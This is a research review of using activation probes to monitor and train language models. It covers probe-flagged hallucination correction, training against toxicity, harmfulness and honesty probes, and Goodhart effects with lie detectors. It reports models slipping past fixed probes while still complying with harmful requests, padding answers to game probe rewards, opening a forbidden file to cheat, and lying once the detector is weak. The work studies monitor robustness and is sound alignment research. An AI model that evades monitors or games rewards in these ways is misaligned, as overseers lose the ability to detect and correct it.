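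Controlling activations by instruction and by feedback requires different abilities. An instruction names the concept, so the model doesn't have to discover anything, and an observer who reads the instruction can also predict which direction will become more active. Neurofeedback provides only a number, and the model has to work out what produces it. The success of instructions shows that a model can change its activations even when the sentence is fixed, so the poor results with feedback must have another cause.

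One likely cause is that the models can't infer from the scores what to change. This can't be the only cause, because models did no better against the monitors when they had information about what was being detected. The kind of property probably matters too. A model can represent bread alongside a sentence about a crowded bus because the two are unrelated. Truth and deception are properties of the sentence itself, or of its relation to the facts, and may be harder to change without changing the words.

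### Larger models

Nobody knows whether much more capable models would do better with feedback. Baldelli's study tested models with 9 billion to 32 billion weights, and the largest model in the other two studies had 70 billion. None of the three tested the leading commercial models. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on most of those models, because computing a readout requires access to the activations, which the companies usually don't provide.

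In existing results, control does not consistently increase with model size. Larger models generally had more control in Ji-An's experiments. In Aoki's, Llama-3.1-70B had the same number of significant results as Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-32B had far fewer than Qwen3-8B. Kowalski and colleagues tested how well models with up to 744 billion weights could control their activations when instructed to, and found that the newest model scored lowest in five of seven model families.

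These models also differ from the most capable ones in more than size. Baldelli's two strongest performers with fixed sentences have 27 billion weights each, while the slightly larger Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B showed no control, so differences in training may matter more than size. Session length might matter too. Fifty turns is a short time to learn from a single number, and a person in a decoded neurofeedback study may make several times as many attempts in a day.

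## Does telling a model what a probe found help it correct its answers?

Telling a model which of its claims a probe has flagged can help it correct them, but this works poorly without further training. In the largest study, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT fixed or withdrew only about a sixth of the false claims the probe caught. Training raised this to more than half, and the complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Most of that reduction came from inserting the model's corrections into its answers, which made the rest of each answer more accurate. Nobody has yet tested whether the flags have to be right for this to happen.

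*Features as Rewards*, by Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, is about hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up and presents as fact. The model receives a question about one claim and can answer in its own words, unlike in the neurofeedback experiments.

### What the model is told

The researchers asked Gemma for long factual answers with as many names, dates and numbers as possible. Each answer contained about 64 checkable claims. To get labels for the probes, they had a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, list the claims in about 77,000 answers and check each claim twice with a web search. Of nearly five million claims, Gemini found 65% supported and 23% contradicted or apparently made up. It could not settle the rest.

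Two probes monitor Gemma's activations as it answers. One marks where each factual claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. A claim gets a flag if that probability is 0.7 or more. On held-out answers in which Gemini had already marked the claims, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94.

The program opens a separate conversation and tells Gemma that it is an expert fact checker, that a student wrote the answer, and that "another grader" flagged one claim as possibly false. Gemma never receives the probability, and the prompt does not mention a probe, a score, activations or the fact that Gemma wrote the answer.

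Gemma should then maintain the claim if it is certain it is true, correct it if it knows the right fact, and retract it if it is unsure. It also writes a short passage that continues the answer, often starting with "...actually, let me check that". The flag shows which claim to check but not what is wrong with it, and Gemma has no web access to find out. The program can insert the passage after the flagged claim and let Gemma continue from there, or save it separately and leave the answer unchanged.

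The wording of the prompt may matter. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that language models often miss errors in their own text that they can catch in someone else's. This "blind spot" rate averaged 64.5%, and models corrected more errors when "Wait" was added after them. Attributing the answer to a student and opening with a phrase of doubt might help Gemma for the same reasons. Prasad and colleagues did not compare their prompt with one that attributed the answer to Gemma, or the flag to its activations.

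### The untrained model's response to a flag

Before training, Gemma corrected 4% of the false claims that the probe had caught and properly retracted another 13%. This was partly because it often didn't know the right answer. When the researchers collected training data, they asked it about more than a million claims that Gemini had found to be false. Gemma tried to correct 48% of them, but 73% of the corrections that Gemini graded failed to fix the error. It retracted only 13% of the claims, but 69% of its retractions withdrew the right thing.

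Gemma defended the remaining 39%, compared with about 37% of the true claims that the probe flagged by mistake. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the true claims that the probe flagged may be unusually doubtful. But the similar rates suggest that Gemma's decision to defend a claim depended little on whether the claim was true.

### Training the model to correct itself

Two more probes scored the passages, one for corrections and one for retractions. They were trained on about 630,000 passages that Gemini had graded. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring passages more likely. Both probes ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma.

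The original Gemma also checked the text of each passage. Unreadable passages received a reward of −0.2, while vague ones and those that mentioned "the student" received 0. The maximum reward was 0.95 for a correction but only 0.65 for a retraction, because retracting is easier. An adjustable penalty kept the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions. After 360 training steps, Gemma corrected 17% of the false claims the probe had caught and properly retracted 36%, with one attempt at each.

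As a side effect of the reward, Gemma learned to stop defending flagged claims. A passage that defended the flagged claim earned 0 even if the claim was true, while any acceptable correction earned at least 0.1. After 60 steps, Gemma kept only about 5% of the true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged, and by the end it kept almost none. The trained model treats a flag as proof of an error, although the prompt still gives it the option to disagree.

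### Where the 58% comes from

The researchers tested the system on 999 new questions. In the full version, Gemma wrote 32 passages for each flagged claim, and the program chose the most common action and inserted the passage with the best probe score. The table shows the average number of false claims per answer across three training runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
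|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained Gemma, passages inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting what the passages fixed and damaged | 7.4 | 13 points |

The 10-point improvement from training doesn't depend on the monitor. Training rewarded Gemma only for its passages about flagged claims, but its ordinary answers also became more accurate. Gemma still made about 63 claims per answer, so the improvement didn't come from saying less.

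The 35 points come from the text that follows the insertions. When Gemma corrects an early mistake, it is less likely to base later claims on that mistake, and it may also become more careful in general. Answers with insertions contained slightly fewer claims, about 59, but the share of claims that were false fell from 25% to 16%, so the drop in the number of claims explains only a small part of the improvement.

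The passages directly caused the last 13 points. They resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer but cast doubt on 0.9 true ones, for a net gain of 2.2.

The next table compares the full system with simpler versions. The first figure follows from applying the study's formula to its published results.

| Version | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma, passages saved separately | 6% |
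| Untrained Gemma, passages inserted | 31% |
| Trained Gemma, passages saved separately | 31% |
| Trained Gemma, passages inserted, one attempt each | 57% |
| Trained Gemma, passages inserted, best of 32 attempts | 58% |

The untrained model's inserted passages resolved only about a fifth of the false claims the probe had caught. Even so, inserting them reduced Gemma's false claims by about a quarter, from 17.5 to 13.0 per answer. Goodfire accepts in its summary of the study that some of the benefit comes from the decision to insert text, whatever the text's quality.

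Repeatedly interrupting an answer with "let me check that" might make the model more cautious, regardless of where the interruptions occur. If so, random flags could produce much of the 35-point gain, and the probe's information would matter less than it seems. The study had no condition with random flags, so it can't show how much of the gain they would produce.

### One hundred false claims

If the trained model makes 100 false claims in answers with inserted passages, the monitor catches 56 and misses 44. Of the 56, Gemma fixes about 12, properly retracts about 20 and mishandles about 24.

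The monitor's precision is 0.85, so its 56 correct flags come with about 10 false alarms. Since the trained model almost never defends a claim, it retracts or "corrects" all 10 of these true claims. The net gain is 32 − 10 = 22 claims out of 100, so false alarms cancel nearly a third of the direct benefit. In one example, an answer mentioned a sculptor called Moreau who refuses to finish a statue, apparently to illustrate contract law. Gemma interrupted to explain that no such sculptor was known.

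Counting claims this way treats a retraction as equal to a correction, although a retraction leaves the reader without the right answer. Some corrections also contain little specific information. In an answer about cardiac arrest, Gemma cited a made-up collision on a particular American motorway as a cause of severe blood loss. It then replaced this with the general statement that internal bleeding or dehydration can be the cause, and Gemini graded the claim as fixed. The new statement was accurate but much less specific than the user had asked for.

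A model that mishandles a claim while correcting its answer can mislead readers in new ways. After inventing some facts about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a landmark American tax case, Gemma wrote that the case did not seem to exist. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken passage disrupted the rest of the answer. In one answer about another real court case, the model corrected a detail, then wrote that it did not know the case, then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

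### The grader, the side effects and the cost

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the data that trained the probes and also judged the final answers, so any mistake the probes learned from its labels would count as a success. Web searches reduce this risk by tying Gemini's judgements to outside evidence. The researchers also checked more than 500 random examples by hand, but they did not report how often they disagreed with Gemini. A different grader or human experts would provide a stronger test.

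Training did little damage to performance on other tasks. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, the trained model scored within about one point of the original. On the tenth, MMLU, a broad knowledge test, its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. When Gemini compared about 1,000 pairs of answers without insertions, it rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time.

The probes also kept working after training. The monitor caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards, when nothing was inserted. The reward probe was at greater risk of failing, because training had pushed Gemma towards passages that the probe scored highly. But it picked equally good passages using the trained model's activations or the original's, and about 55% of the caught claims were resolved in both cases.

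Cost was the main reason to use probes as rewards. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Gemini's web searches alone would have cost at least $344,000, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the labels that the probes needed, which would have added a large one-time cost of roughly $60,000, assuming one search per request at the same price.

The researchers also tried training that takes less compute, in which Gemma imitated the passages they had used to train the reward probes. With insertions, this version reduced false claims by 39% in a single run, which is better than the untrained model's 31% but well short of 57%.

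### Using the probe to choose between answers

A probe can also help without telling the model anything, by choosing the best of several attempts. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained Gemma write 256 passages for each flagged claim. When the reward probes chose among them, the share of caught false claims that the passages resolved rose from 17% to 34%. When Gemma gave the passages written ratings from 1 to 10, the share reached only 22%. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of its corrections that its written ratings lacked. In an earlier version of the project, training on those ratings made the model hallucinate more.

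The benefit does not extend to every task. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem was wrong. On new problems, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B. But when the probe was used to choose among 12 solutions to the same problem, accuracy was 62%, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer and 56% for choosing at random. Choosing a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 88%.

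The probe's high AUROC may partly reflect its ability to tell hard problems from easy ones, which doesn't help with choosing between solutions to the same problem. When the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the probe's scores differed by only 0.55 standard deviations on average. If the scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. A developer who wants to use a probe to select answers should therefore test it on competing answers to the same question.

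### When a second attempt helps

Flagging a wrong answer helps only if the model can do better on a second try. Yuan and colleagues asked two Qwen models to retry every maths problem, and accuracy fell by three points. When the researchers requested retries only for wrong answers, accuracy rose by just one point. No probe could have flagged the errors more accurately, so the main obstacle was the models' limited ability to find and fix them.

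Simple arithmetic gives slightly better results. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a probe correctly flagged 178 wrong calculation steps and wrongly flagged 22 correct ones. With the most successful follow-up message, the model fixed 11.8% of the wrong steps, or about 21, and left all 22 correct ones alone. A model can recompute a sum from numbers already in the text, but Gemma can't recall a date it never learned.

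Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, had less success with longer calculations. They inserted a wrong result into an early step and trained a probe to detect it. The probe had an AUROC above 0.98 in all five setups, but its score barely predicted whether the final answer would be wrong, because the models sometimes recovered from the error. Asking the model to recheck its work made about as many correct answers wrong as it fixed. Using the probe to choose among several new attempts worked better. With Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed four answers and made none wrong, although four is too few to support much of a conclusion.

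The largest gain comes from models that count objects in pictures. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that asking for a correction when a probe detected an error improved accuracy on all four image sets, by up to 16 percentage points. When corrections were instead triggered by entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, accuracy fell on two of the four sets. This comparison is the best available evidence that it matters which answers a model is asked to reconsider. As the title suggests, the right count may already be present in the activations, which would make these errors unusually easy to correct.

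### Correction without a readout

Models sometimes correct themselves without being shown any readout of their internal activity. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models by adding a direction to their activations as they wrote. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began by describing standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, even though the steering continued.

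Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. Some of the behaviour seems to depend on activity that tracks whether the text is off topic. When the researchers switched off 26 sparse autoencoder features chosen because they track this, restarts fell to 5.5%. Switching off random features did not reduce successful recoveries.

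A prompt telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised restarts to 31.7% and successful recoveries to 14.8%, but about half of the restarts succeeded with or without the prompt. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction had a similar result. Training on more examples made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed flat.

Prasad and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they trained Gemma to imitate corrections. In their first attempt, the share of claims it fixed rose by only two to four percentage points. Rewarding Gemma for passages that the probes scored as successful worked much better. Imitation may mainly teach a model what a correction looks like, while rewarding good corrections may teach it which ones work. But recovering from steering and checking facts are very different tasks, and neither study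 tested this explanation directly.

### A test with false flags

No published experiment appears to have shown a model a probe's confidence, or a description of the model's activations, and measured whether its factual answers improved. None appears to have given a model deliberately false flags for comparison, either. Aoki and colleagues showed models real truth-probe scores and random ones, but the models had to repeat a fixed sentence and could not correct it.

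A request alone can change what a model writes. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *An Explanation of Intrinsic Self-Correction via Linear Representations and Latent Concepts*, repeatedly told a small model to make its text less toxic, without showing it any score. After one instruction, the average toxicity rating fell from 0.14 to 0.08. A fair test of probe flags therefore has to use the same request in every condition and vary only the information that comes with it.

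Studies of human neurofeedback often give control subjects a recording of someone else's feedback. Baldelli and colleagues considered similar controls for language models but used random scores, partly because shuffling each session's real scores would have required too much computing. For factual answers, a recording from another answer wouldn't work because its flags would refer to claims the new answer doesn't contain. A tester could instead move each flag to a claim of the same kind within the answer, such as from one date to another or from one name to another.

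In the Gemma study, the monitor flagged about 12 claims per answer, about 11 of them false. Twelve randomly placed flags would hit only three or four false claims. The 35-point gain would be due to general caution if the rest of the answer improved just as much with random flags, and to the probe's information if it improved only with the real ones. A third group of answers, with a general request to check for errors but no flags, would show whether misplaced flags do harm.

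The same method could test whether a model benefits from seeing a probe's confidence. The tester would show the model some flagged claims with their real probabilities and others with probabilities shuffled among the flagged claims. A model that used the numbers well would defend claims flagged at 0.7 more often than claims flagged at 0.95, and would make fewer mistakes with the real numbers than with the shuffled ones. The test would not work on the trained Gemma, because it no longer defends any claims. The tester would need the original model, or one also trained with rewards for defending true claims.

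## Can training on readouts improve behaviour and leave the readouts usable?

Training on readouts has made small language models less harmful and more honest, and a newly trained probe could still detect the target property afterwards. The original probe often stops working if the training algorithm can send a gradient through it. It keeps working much better when the algorithm uses its scores only to rank answers or reward their text. Most of these experiments are small, and several ran only once.

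### Three training routes

Suppose a model answers a rude comment with an insult 40% of the time and with a polite reply 60% of the time. A toxicity probe scores the insult at 0.9 and the polite reply at 0.1, so the average score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Training can lower this average in two ways. If the model writes the insult only 20% of the time, the average falls to 0.26. If the model still writes the insult 40% of the time, but with different activations that the probe scores at 0.3, the average falls further, to 0.18, even though the behaviour hasn't changed.

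Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the gradient into the same two parts:

change in average score = effect of writing different answers + effect of changing the score of a given answer

The three main ways of training on a probe differ in which part reaches the model's weights.

The first route adds a penalty to the training loss. Wehner and Fritz use

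L = L_LM + λ × p_probe(h)

where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, h is the model's average activation at one layer, p_probe(h) is the probe's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalty is

λ × p(1 − p) × w · ∂h/∂θ

where w stands for the probe's weights and θ for the model's. The part p(1 − p) × w gives the rates from the earlier worked example, at which each activation changes the score, and ∂h/∂θ converts them into a change for every weight in the model. The penalty therefore moves the measured activations directly.

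The second route uses the probe to choose the preferred answer, y⁺, and the rejected one, y⁻, before running DPO:

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the reference model's probability, σ is the logistic function and β controls how far the model may move from the reference. The formula contains neither the activations h nor the probe's score. Each gradient step makes one answer more likely and the other less likely. It also shifts the activations, because they depend on the weights being updated, but the probe doesn't determine the direction of that shift.

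The third route rewards a finished answer according to the activations it produces in a frozen copy of the original model:

reward = −p_probe(h₀)

Prasad and colleagues used this design to train Gemma's corrections, and *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses it to train a model to write practice tasks. Because the activations h₀ depend only on the text, the second part of the gradient is absent. The probe also has to distinguish between the answers the model currently writes. If it gives them all nearly the same reward, reinforcement learning has almost no signal to train on, even if the probe did well on its test set.

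In a variant of this route, the probe runs on the model being trained, but the algorithm treats the score as a fixed number. This removes the second part of the gradient at each step, although the activations still change between steps.

### An early test on sycophancy

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Reward models can encourage it, because the people whose judgements they learn from often prefer answers that agree with them. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on the activations of a reward model and subtracted its score from the reward:

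new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

They chose λ so that the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the original reward. For each of 300 poems, a user said they liked or disliked it, and a language model then wrote up to 32 pieces of feedback. A program kept the piece with the highest reward. GPT-4 judged whether that feedback was more positive than feedback written without knowing the user's opinion.

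Choosing from more candidates made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion of the poem with the original reward, and less with the new one. This showed that a probe's score could counteract a fault in a reward model. But Papadatos and Freedman didn't train the language model, and choosing the best of 32 answers is weak optimisation compared with hundreds of training steps.

### Preference pairs and penalties for toxicity

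Wehner and Fritz tested the first two routes on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, by having it respond to toxic online comments. For the preference route, they generated pairs of answers from 10,000 comments. One version used a single probe to choose between the answers, another used the average of ten probes, and a third used a text classifier with no access to the activations.

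For the penalty route, they trained the model to predict 10,000 toxic comments while penalising activations that looked toxic. This simulates the situation of a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered social media without picking up its tone.

After training, the researchers measured the share of toxic answers to 100 new comments. They also tested the probes used in training, probes held out from it, and new probes trained on the changed model. The share of toxic answers was 0.23 before preference training and 0.22 before the penalty experiment.

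| Training | Toxicity rate | AUROC of training probes | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs from text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference pairs from 1 probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference pairs from 10 probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from 1 probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
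| Toxic comments, penalty from 10 probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Surprisingly, toxicity remained easier to detect after training on the probes' choices than after training on the text classifier's. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference learning requires the model to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, so when a probe defines the difference, training encourages the model to keep the features that the probe uses.

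This explanation is incomplete. The text classifier's pairs also require the model to distinguish toxic answers from harmless ones, and the probes had learned to detect toxicity from that same classifier's labels. The pairs the probes chose might differ more clearly along the direction the probes measure, but the experiment didn't test this.

The result could also be noise, because each method had only one run. The toxicity rates of 0.11 and 0.15 differ by four answers out of 100, and chance would often produce a gap that large. Even the fall from 0.23 to 0.14 is less than two standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent. All three preference runs ended well below the starting rate, so the training probably did reduce toxicity, but there is too little data to rank the methods. The text classifier also had an advantage, because it scored the final answers as well as choosing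 the pairs for its own run.

The penalty reduced toxicity much less, from a rate of 0.38 to 0.35, a difference of three answers. Wehner and Fritz also tried penalties up to 1,000 times as strong and three ways of combining ten probes. In those runs, the rate varied between 0.32 and 0.42 with no steady trend, compared with 0.40 without a penalty.

This weak result is unsurprising given the design. The penalty applied to the model's activations on comments other people had written, so the model couldn't reduce it by writing something kinder. It had to predict toxic text while keeping its activations harmless-looking. Training could therefore use only the second part of the gradient, which doesn't require any change in the model's own answers.

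### Updating the probe during training

A penalty can work better if it applies to what the model writes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers at every training step, ran a probe on each token's activations and sent the gradient back through the probe. A KL penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

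The researchers tested this on two models that complied with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour. When the probe stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary while the model continued to comply. When they refitted the probe to the model's current activations after every step, harmfulness fell substantially.

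The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest. On 100 prompts that pressured the model to contradict its stated beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. General performance stayed about the same.

New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty in the trained models. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (0.88 and 0.89 in the original models) and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 in the original models). Libon and colleagues conclude that training against probes doesn't have to prevent later monitoring.

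Some of the reduction in harmfulness came from a loss of coherence. A probe can penalise a harmful answer but doesn't specify what a good one would be, and the selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama interpreted "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were incoherent. The honesty experiment didn't have this loss of coherence, and the model often challenged the false claim it had been asked to defend.

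### The same task with and without a gradient through the probe

A developer who trains a new probe needs new labelled examples and has to know that the old probe has failed, so Fel and colleagues at Goodfire also tested the original probe. They repeated the harmfulness experiment on both models and compared Libon's method with a reward from a frozen copy of the original model. The reward measured how far an answer's activations lay along a harmfulness direction, which is the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers.

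| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe questions answered | AUROC of original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, gradient through probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama before training | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama, gradient through probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama, reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

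The reward reduced harmfulness further and barely affected the original probe, but it also made the models refuse more harmless questions. Training with the gradient made the original probe much less accurate within 50 steps. After 400 steps on Mistral, the probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87, which shows that the model still represented harmfulness even though the original probe no longer measured it.

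The two methods differ in more than the gradient, so Fel and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, they used the same kind of probe as a reward without sending a gradient through it, and the original probe's AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. In the other, they started with a method that didn't send a gradient through the model's own activations and added a penalty that did. The original probe's AUROC then dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. These tests are fairly good evidence that the gradient causes the damage, but each setting had only one run, and Goodfire also developed the reward method that did better.

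In a second experiment, with three runs per method, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, which was in a file it was told not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Discarding those attempts before each update prevented this increase in only one of three runs.

Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated the cheating and raised the share of puzzles the model solved honestly to between 96% and 98%, whether or not a gradient passed through the probe. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles that the model hadn't trained on, where the original model opened a forbidden file in 30% of attempts and the models trained with a probe in at most 0.4%.

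Training with the gradient reduced the original probe's accuracy more than training without it. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, fell from 0.98 to 0.57 with the gradient (chance is 0.5), but only to between 0.87 and 0.90 without it. New probes reached at least 0.97 in every case. Some of the fall could have come from scores shifting past a fixed threshold while their order stayed the same, as Wehner and Fritz suspect happened in their penalty experiment. That can't explain the harmfulness results, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

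In this experiment, the "frozen copy" was a different, larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, so the results can't show how much of its performance came from being frozen and how much from its size.

### Gaming the reward through text

Even with a frozen copy, a model can write text that misleads the probe. When Fel and colleagues trained for longer, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless.

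In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found a more serious failure. They trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-0.5B had solved an arithmetic puzzle, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98. They then trained the model with the probe's score as the only reward. The probe ran on a separate copy of the model, which they replaced with the latest version each round.

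Over 100 steps, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, an earlier version of the model learned to fill its answers with phrases such as "Let me analyze this step by step". These phrases had been more common in correct solutions when the researchers trained the probe, but by the end of the run they had almost no relation to correctness.

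Multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact arithmetic check prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most a tenth of the full reward. Using the probe only to choose which four of eight attempts to learn from also prevented it. Neither method clearly improved accuracy over the exact check alone. Both methods also need a way to check answers, which developers often lack when they would most want to use a probe.

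Evaluations also need an independent check. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a frozen copy to reward a model for avoiding "performative" reasoning, and measures success partly by the score of the same probe that supplies the reward. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment, such a measure would have looked nearly perfect while the model got worse at arithmetic.

### Changing activations without a score

Developers can also use a direction in the activations to influence training without giving the model any score to satisfy. Casademunt and colleagues introduced one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. At each training step, the method removes the part of the activation that lies along an unwanted direction:

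h′ = h − (h · v)v

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The model has to fit the training data without using that direction, so it should learn less of the unwanted concept.

Chen and colleagues proposed the opposite intervention, preventative steering, in the same year. It uses persona vectors, each of which is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it doesn't. The developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training texts score 10 for flattery and the model starts at 2. Training would normally push the model towards 10. If the vector supplies the missing 8, the model can match the texts without changing, and removing the vector returns it to about 2. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe this as "explaining away"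 the trait, and treat subtracting a probe's score from a reward as another way to do this.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering and concept ablation in nine experiments where the training data taught one wanted trait and one unwanted trait. In one experiment, a model learned to answer in French from texts that also gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. Training on such advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. On average, preventative steering was among the existing methods that best balanced keeping the wanted trait with suppressing the unwanted one, and concept ablation did worse. The researchers' own method did better than both, but the uncertainty was large and the ranking varied between experiments.

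*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested concept ablation for a different purpose, to reduce the traces that training on a narrow subject leaves in a model's activations. Removing five directions during training reduced the traces only modestly.

Such results may be limited partly because a model can learn to represent the same concept elsewhere. Fel and colleagues show this mathematically for a simple linear model. Once a direction is removed, no gradient reaches it, so training leaves the old representation unchanged. But the concept would still help lower the loss, so training builds a new representation of it in the remaining directions.

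They found a related effect in an image model that had to identify birds regardless of the background. After they applied a similar erasure method at one layer, a new linear probe could barely detect the background (AUROC 0.59), but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect it again. Removing a direction can therefore make a probe fail even though the model never receives the probe's score.

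Fel and colleagues also tried penalising a model's use of a concept instead of the concept's presence. They worked with OLMo 3 7B, which becomes more sycophantic during preference training even though fewer than 1% of the training answers look sycophantic. Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward did little better than training the model less. Preventative steering had moderate success. The best method multiplied the sensitivity of the model's preferences to the sycophancy direction by the activity along that direction, then penalised the square of the result. It kept sycophancy near its starting level and preserved most of the other benefits of training.

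After training, the original sycophancy direction still detected sycophancy well (AUROC 0.93, down from 0.98), and a new linear probe made no errors. A gradient that passes through the activations therefore doesn't always ruin a probe. But a model can reduce this product either by ignoring the concept or by no longer representing it. Applying the same penalty to the last layer of the image model largely erased the background from the activations, and even a new nonlinear probe could no longer detect it reliably.

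## When does training teach a model to satisfy the detector instead?

Training can teach a model to satisfy a detector when bad answers that the detector misses earn more reward than good ones and the training method can find those bad answers. In the main study of this problem, reinforcement learning with a lie detector produced mostly honest models when the detector caught at least 90% of lies, but models that lied in most of their answers when it caught less than about 70%.

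### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it for control. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) cites the better-known form, Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target.

A probe is a measure of this kind. Researchers fit it to texts written without the probe in mind, in which a certain pattern of activations usually accompanies a lie. Once training rewards low probe scores, the model's answers change, and that pattern may no longer accompany lies in the new answers.

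*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and each could affect a probe. Because the probe's scores are imperfect, a program that keeps the lowest-scoring of 32 answers will tend to pick one whose score is too low by luck (regressional). Optimisation can push answers far outside the range of texts on which the probe was accurate (extremal). A probe may respond to something that only accompanies honesty, such as an apologetic tone, so that training produces more apologies without reducing the number of lies (causal). Finally, a learner may seek out the probe's mistakes because it gains from them (adversarial).

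The distortion is larger when changing the score costs less. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses a predictor fitted to clean data and then applied to people who can alter their own data at a cost. Suppose the predictor gives a measurement the weight w, and altering the measurement by d costs c × d² / 2. The person gains w × d in score, so the best choice is d = w / c, which raises the score by w² / c. This distortion quadruples when w doubles and halves when c doubles. A KL penalty is roughly comparable to a higher c, because it penalises large changes to a model's answers.

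### A lie detector that helps label data

Cundy and Gleave, of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, studied what happens when raters who are easily fooled get help from a lie detector. In their method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), a cheap rater judges most answers, but any answer the detector flags goes to an expensive expert who can recognise a lie.

The researchers used commercial language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 scenarios. Each scenario contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app has accidentally recommended adult content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that use of the app has risen by 12%. An answer counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts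 the background facts, regardless of intent.

The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the scenarios, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the data they used for preference learning. They then varied the detector's threshold to see how the true positive rate affected the outcome.

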